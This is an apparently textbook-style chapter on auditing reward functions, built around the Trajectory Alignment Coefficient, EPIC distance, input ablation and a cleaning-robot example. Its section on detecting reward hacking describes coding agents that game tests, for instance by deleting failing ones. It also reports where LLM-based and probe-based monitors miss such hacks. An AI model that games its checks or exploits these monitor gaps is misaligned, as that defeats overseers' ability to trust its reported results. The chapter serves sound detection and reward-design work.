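A second lie detector kept for testing can reveal a problem only after training has changed the model. Designers can catch many mistakes before training a policy by calculating the reward for a few runs, editing the inputs one at a time, and comparing the reward function with another one. They still have to watch the trained agent, because nobody can anticipate every run.

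### Ranking runs before training

The designer picks two runs that people would clearly agree on how to rank and adds up the reward for each. If the reward function ranks them the other way round, it has a fault. Knox and colleagues used this test to find that seven of nine driving rewards favoured crashing over staying parked. They count a wrong ranking as a definite fault, but a missing or redundant term as only a warning.

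A similar calculation shows how much risk a reward function accepts. The designer looks for the probability of success p at which a risky run is worth exactly as much as doing nothing. In the example where a successful trip scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, this means solving

0 = 10p − 50(1 − p)

which gives p = 5/6. The reward function therefore favours driving as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. It is hard to judge whether −50 is a large enough penalty, but anyone can see that one crash in six is too many.

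With more than a few runs, a single score helps. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If P pairs of runs have the same order under the reward function as in a person's ranking, Q pairs have the opposite order and there are no ties, the coefficient is

(P − Q) / (P + Q)

The coefficient ranges from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect match. The driving example has four options: success, parking, a crash, and a gamble with a 10% chance of a crash. That makes six pairs, and only the gamble and parking are in the wrong order, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. It would be the same if the wrong pair concerned a slightly jerky ride, so the designer should also check which pairs are in the wrong order.

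The runs have to differ. Muslimani and colleagues took theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards. Coefficients from 12 such runs closely matched those from 1,200 in the small grid with food and water that Booth and colleagues used. Eleven practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for that grid. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% when they also saw the coefficient. The ranking they worked from came from the task's true performance measure, so it had none of the mistakes a person might make.

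A follow-up by Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. Six of them saw the coefficient, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who didn't see it. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The study assumed that the eight inputs were enough to express what the expert wanted. If a designer can't find any weights that order every pair correctly, an input may be missing or in the wrong form.

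### Doing nothing, or pursuing one term

For any reward function, it is worth scoring a run in which the agent does nothing. Knox lists a driving reward, published by Wang and colleagues in 2020, that gives 100 points when the car reaches its goal and −50 if it crashes or runs out of time. Leaving aside the terms that apply during the drive, a car that never moves runs out of time and loses as much as one that crashes. Running a red light ends the drive and loses only 10 points, so a car that can't reach its goal in time scores better by running one.

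For each term, the designer should also imagine an agent that maximizes that term and ignores the rest. If this agent earns more total reward than one that behaves sensibly, the term has too much weight or the agent can collect it repeatedly. The robot that dumps its dirt to pick it up again is one such agent. These calculations need no human ranking, but they test only the terms already in the function, so they can't reveal an input that nobody thought of.

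### Editing one input at a time

A reward model has no separate terms to examine, but a designer can change one input and see whether the output changes as it should. Removing a patch of dirt from the cleaning robot's record should raise the reward, and changing the time of day should not affect it.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) did this in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* with a reward model for a simple grid. The agent had to reach a goal block that appeared in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the goal and 0 otherwise. The model learned from images of an expert's moves, labelled with the true reward, and matched those rewards closely.

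The researchers first calculated how strongly the output responded to small changes in each pixel. The model turned out to depend mainly on the image after each move and hardly at all on the one before. To give the right reward for the right reason, it would have needed the earlier image to find out where the goal was. They then made images that would not occur in the original grid:

| Edited image | Correct reward | Learned reward |
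|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, with the agent on one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals, with the agent on one | 1 | Negative |

The model had learned to output 1 when no goal was visible and a lower value when one was. This had worked in training because the agent hides the goal by standing on it.

Despite this error, policies trained on the learned reward did almost as well as those trained on the true one in a new grid with two goals. The learned reward was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best thing to do. Michaud and colleagues point out that the same reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

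They found a similar shortcut in Seaquest, an Atari game. The reward model depended mainly on the on-screen score because it changes whenever the player earns a point. When they hid the score without retraining the model, its output became much noisier. A policy trained on this noisy reward still scored 540, compared with 712 when the score was visible. Scores for policies trained on the true reward also fell when the on-screen score was hidden, from 1,746 to 934, so the reward model can't explain the whole drop.

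Editing inputs therefore shows which ones a reward function uses, but not whether using them will make the policy worse. It can also raise false alarms, because if two inputs always change together in the real world, editing only one produces a combination that the reward model has never scored.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

When a simulator supplies the true reward, the designer can measure how far the proxy is from it using EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020). EPIC ignores changes such as doubling every reward or adding a potential-based shaping term, because neither changes which policy is best. Subtracting one reward from the other would be misleading because it would count both changes as differences.

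EPIC first replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with an adjusted version:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over those draws. The terms inside the brackets cancel any shaping. In the earlier docking example, three spots had potentials of −12, −9 and −6, and moving from the first to the second earned 3 points of shaping. With no discounting and each spot equally likely, a random move earns an average of 0 points of shaping from the second spot, 3 from the first and 0 from a spot chosen at random, so the adjusted shaping is 3 + 0 − 3 − 0 = 0.

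The next step is to compare the two adjusted rewards over a set of recorded steps and calculate their correlation ρ, which measures how closely they rise and fall together. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, and a correlation of −1 gives a distance of 1. *STARC* (2023) explains that two rewards have a distance of 0 if they differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor.

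Suppose the proxy reward counts dirt in the cleaning robot's camera image, and the true reward counts it on the simulator's stored map. In the training data, the robot mostly faced the floor, and the two rewards have a correlation of 0.9, so the distance between them is √(0.1/2), or 0.22. Under the trained policy, the robot spends much more time facing walls. Over the states it visits, the correlation is only 0.2, so the distance is √(0.8/2), or 0.63.

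The second figure matters more because it covers the states in which the trained robot collects its reward. Training moves the policy towards states that the proxy scores highly, including some that it scores too highly, which may be rare in the training data. Ordinary test accuracy misled Tien and colleagues for much the same reason.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between the proxy and the true reward limits how much true reward the agent loses by optimising the proxy. The proof requires the recorded steps to cover what the best policy for each reward would do, so the designer needs examples of good behaviour as well as the trained policy's own runs. The limit can also be too loose to help. For a reward that is always 1 or −1, with a discount factor of 0.99 and the best possible coverage, a distance of 0.22 gives a limit of about 350, although no policy could lose more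 than 200.

To show the effect of poor coverage, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a small maze. It equals the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. They compared it with a reward model trained directly on true reward values.

| | Ordinary reward model | Mirage |
|---|---|---|
| Distance on random moves | 0.036 | 0.017 |
| Distance on an expert's moves | 0.034 | 0.00005 |
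| Distance on a mixture of both | 0.026 | 0.397 |
| True score of a policy trained on it | −5.47 | −30.4 |

Training on the true reward scored −5.19. Mirage looked like the better reward when tested on either random moves or expert moves alone. The mixture revealed Mirage's flaw because the expert's moves took the agent around the wall and the random moves then took it off the usual path.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's adjustment pairs states at random, so the reward model has to score steps unlike any in its training data, such as a jump across the room, and those scores may be inaccurate. EPIC also needs another reward function to compare the proxy with. If there is no true reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models learned by different methods, since a result that several methods reach is more likely to be right.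 But if all the models learned from the same morning runs, they may rely on the same distractor.

### Dropping an input and retraining

Once the designer can train policies, input ablation gives more direct evidence. The designer removes one input, refits the reward, trains a new policy, and compares the new policy with the old one on a measure that neither reward used. The same procedure works for adding an input.

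Editing an input leaves the reward's weights fixed, but after an ablation the weight on the missing input can move to others, as it did when Tien and colleagues hid the food from their reward model. If performance falls, the reward probably needed the input. If performance stays the same, the input may be useless, or another input may carry the same information. For example, removing the clock may change nothing because the brightness of the image also shows whether it is morning. Inputs suspected of carrying the same information should therefore be removed together.

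The number of training runs grows quickly. With eight optional inputs, there are eight ways to drop one and 28 ways to drop two. Each version needs several runs with different random starting points, because two runs on the same reward can produce quite different policies.

### A measure kept out of the reward

Training nearly always raises the proxy reward, so the designer needs a separate measure of the true objective. If the proxy keeps rising while this measure falls over several evaluations, the policy is probably exploiting a fault in the reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments, scores the agent on a performance function that is hidden from it. A real project might use a thorough inspection of a few runs, hidden tests or a human review. The measure will fall only if it covers what went wrong, so the best measure uses different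 sensors or people from those that supply the reward.

A measure kept out of the reward can still overstate performance if the designer redesigns the reward every time the measured score is low. Suppose a designer tries 20 equally good versions, and chance makes their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best-scoring version will look about 5.6 points better than it really is. Retesting it on fresh runs would correct this.

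Fresh runs don't reveal what the measure itself misses. If the inspector never lifts the rug, a reward that trains the robot to push dirt under it will look like an improvement. The more versions of the reward the designer tries, the more likely it is that one will score best for such a reason. The agent never receives the measure, but the designer's choices gradually fit the reward to it, so an independent check must also stay independent of the people redesigning the reward.

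Knox and colleagues accept two reasons for changing a reward after watching a trained agent. The change may affect only a shaping term that the designer keeps separate, or the designer may have learned something new about what the task requires from the agent's behaviour. In the second case, it helps to write down the new requirement before looking at more scores, and to keep another measure in reserve.

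### Detecting reward hacking in large numbers of runs

People can't read every attempt in a large training run, so developers use automatic detectors. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 public datasets of reward hacking and tested several inexpensive language models as detectors on about 5,000 transcripts. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen hack higher than a randomly chosen honest attempt. The last two columns separate two datasets of long attempts that use tools from the rest.

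| Detector | AUROC | Honest attempts flagged | Accuracy, long tool-use attempts | Accuracy, other transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

Four of the five were clearly less accurate on the long attempts, which are the closest to what coding agents do in training. The share of hacks they caught was also about 25 to 28 percentage points lower on those attempts.

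Even a 2.2% false-alarm rate can be a problem when hacking is rare. If 1% of 100,000 attempts are hacks, a detector that catches 90% of them flags 900 hacks and 2,178 honest attempts, so only 29% of the flagged attempts are hacks. People could still review all 3,078 flagged attempts, but penalising them automatically would mostly penalise honest attempts.

The choice of inputs also matters for detectors. Removing the written reasoning from the transcripts lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC from 0.977 to 0.950 on a smaller test set, but raised a much smaller Qwen model's AUROC from 0.779 to 0.849. Training with a bad reward may also make the reasoning less useful. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), monitors mostly failed by missing hacks, and in some runs the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

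Hidden tests can misclassify both honest solutions and hacks. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports honest solutions that failed them and a hack that passed them. It also found hacking in attempts that failed the visible tests. An agent that deletes one failing test, for instance, may still fail another. A detector trained only on successful hacks can learn to ignore these failed attempts.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a detector that reads the internal states of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, while it writes code. When the training labels covered only successful hacks, detectors scored an AUC (the same measure as above) between 0.133 and 0.650 on attempted hacks, where guessing would give 0.5. Labelling every attempt raised this to between 0.962 and 0.998. The best version, which also used features of the finished code, reached 0.997 when comparing attempts at the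 same problem.

Jiang and colleagues then used the detector as a penalty in training. The share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the detector stayed accurate as the model changed. This is encouraging, but the model was small and had at most three turns per problem. A detector used in the reward also still needs a separate check.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) reports that, in ordinary reinforcement learning, six detectors together caught 81.7% of hacking across 15,247 training episodes, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. Detection also has to continue throughout training. In one experiment in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), hacking grew gradually until it dominated, while a simple classifier stayed near 50%.

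These rates come from benchmarks and research experiments, so they may not hold in a frontier company's training run. A developer can estimate the number of missed hacks by having people review a random sample of the attempts that the detector passed. If the reviewers check 300 and find no hacks, the true rate among all the passed attempts is probably below 1%, provided the reviewers can recognise a hack.

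### An audit of the cleaning robot's reward

A designer proposes a reward with two inputs for the robot vacuum cleaner. The robot gets 3 points for each patch of dirt that passes its suction counter and loses 1 point per step for each patch in its camera image. An open room has ten patches, with a vase in front of the last one. The robot clears one patch per step, and going round the vase takes four extra steps. The designer imagines four runs of 30 steps, asks the householder to rank them, and adds up the reward for each run.

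| Run | Householder's rank | Proposed reward | Ceiling camera, 50 points for the vase | Ceiling camera, 300 points for the vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans and goes round the vase | 1 | −19 | −49 | −49 |
| Turns to face a wall | 2 | 0 | −300 | −300 |
| Faces a wall, dropping and collecting one patch | 3 | 22 | −284 | −284 |
| Cleans and breaks the vase | 4 | −15 | −95 | −345 |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | | −0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |

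The best run scores lowest under the proposed reward. The designer drops the suction counter, takes the dirt count from a ceiling camera and adds a penalty for breaking the vase. With a penalty of 50, careful cleaning scores highest, but breaking the vase still scores higher than leaving the floor dirty, even though the householder would prefer the dirty floor. A penalty of 300 corrects that. One pair of runs is still in the wrong order, because the robot that keeps dropping the same patch of dirt has slightly less dirt on the floor on average than the one that sits still. The householder ranks it lower because of the noise, which isn't an input.

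The designer then edits the inputs of a recorded run. Changing the clock has no effect, as it should. Blacking out the ceiling camera raises the reward to 0, so the designer makes a missing image count as ten dirty patches. Hiding the vase's fragments under the sofa removes the penalty, so the designer bases the penalty on whether the vase is still standing in its place.

During training, a person moves the furniture after a few randomly chosen runs and counts the remaining patches of dirt. The average reward rises from −120 to −60, but the count rises from two patches to five. The robot has learned to push dirt under the sofa, where the ceiling camera can't see it. The designer brings back the suction counter, this time to confirm that dirt missing from the image has gone into the bin, and deducts any that the robot lets out again. Because the inspections have influenced the reward, the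 designer starts weighing the bin's contents after each run and keeps that figure out of the next redesign.
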